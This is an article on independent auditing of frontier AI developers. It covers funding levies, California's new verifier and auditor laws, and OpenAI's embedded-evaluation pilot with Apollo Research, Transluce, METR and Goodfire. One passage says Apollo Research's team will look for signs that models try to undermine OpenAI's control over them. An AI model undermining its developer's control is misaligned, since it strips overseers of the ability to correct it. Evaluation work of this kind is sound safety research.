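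A levy would separate the two decisions. If developers with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.05 per cent of it, the levy would raise $50 million a year, enough for 12 audits at $4 million each. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay $250,000, and one with $5 million would pay $2,500. However, careful developers would help pay for the scrutiny of careless ones. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a partial precedent. It inspects financial auditors and gets most of its money from fees on listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

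Public institutes don't need repeat business from developers, and they can use classified information that private assessors can't. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company's work with the American and British institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. But a government can cut an institute's budget, and an institute without legal powers depends on developers' cooperation, just as METR does. The EU has those powers, and Stan reports that it appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

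### California's certified verifiers

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations will report annually to the agency and the legislature.

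The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems a company must have to comply with state law. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

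The official summary of SB 813 mentions no duty for developers to hire a verifier, so demand will have to come from other laws, customers, insurers or public purchasing. An early version of the bill gave developers a strong incentive to get certified, because if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The final summary does not include this presumption. Without it, certification is less attractive, but a lenient verifier also can't protect a careless developer from lawsuits in this way.

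Earlier versions would also have let the state charge verifiers fees to recover its costs. The final summary doesn't mention the fees either, so it is unclear who will pay. High fees would be hardest on non-profits and universities. An earlier version expressly allowed academic institutions to act as auditors, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A professor who tests a public chatbot out of curiosity probably won't have to register, because that isn't an audit of compliance with state law.

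OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. The worry about cost is reasonable, especially for a small company that might have to pay for a different audit in each state. But international standards can take years, and Illinois developers will need auditors from 2028.

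### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. At an illustrative $20,000 per person per month, those 24 person-months would cost $480,000, about as much as a level 1 audit.

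Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a shorter, six-week pilot. OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce, a non-profit, accepts no payment and so must fund its own staff. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction on internal models is serious because a model can do harm before its release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so it would know if Transluce found that an internal model was dangerous, but the public would not.

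Apollo Research has similar limits. Its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

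Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

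Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will still see raw reasoning, internal tests and safety-case documents, which is closer to level 2 than level 1. But six weeks is a normal length for a level 1 audit, and a level 2 audit takes months. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it does not meet the promise, which seems right.

### Are there enough assessors?

Demand for assessors is growing. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The EU's code already allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators.

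Whether there are enough assessors depends on the level of assurance. If each of the 12 companies with published safety policies had one assessment a year on the scale of Apollo Research's, the work would take 24 people full time, which the field could probably supply. Continuous oversight by 20 people at each company would take 240, many of them with rare skills in weapons or security. AI agents can do some of the reading, as they did for METR, but people still have to check their work.

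Brundage and colleagues want the field to grow quickly without lowering its standards, and recommend accrediting auditors. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, which would help academics who lack the money or lawyers to negotiate access. Academics would still have to pay for computing. A university group repeating METR's investigation would need the transcripts and another $400,000 in credits.

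### Are they independent enough?

Goodfire's role in the OpenAI pilot shows how close an assessor can get to a company. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale still creates a conflict of interest that a ban on audit fees would not remove.

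Assessors respond to such concerns mainly through disclosure. METR publishes who paid for what, Transluce will document its working conditions using a shared standard, and Apollo Research regards the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Readers can then judge how much a company influenced a report, but the company can still decide which assessors to invite back.

Another criticism is that too many assessors come from effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI catastrophes, and so neglect more ordinary harms. OpenAI's pilot gives this some support, since none of the four announced assessments focuses on discrimination or emotional reliance. But OpenAI had a large say in what they cover. Transluce also studies child safety, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover emotional dependence and self-harm, which they note the laws in California and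 New York leave out.

Overlap between organisations is easier to document than people's beliefs. METR investigated OpenAI with help from Redwood Research, and people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for more of the work their organisations do. Another co-author is from UL Solutions, a product-testing company. A regulator that assigned auditors could mix backgrounds, for example by pairing an AI safety group with a product-testing firm or a team of clinicians.
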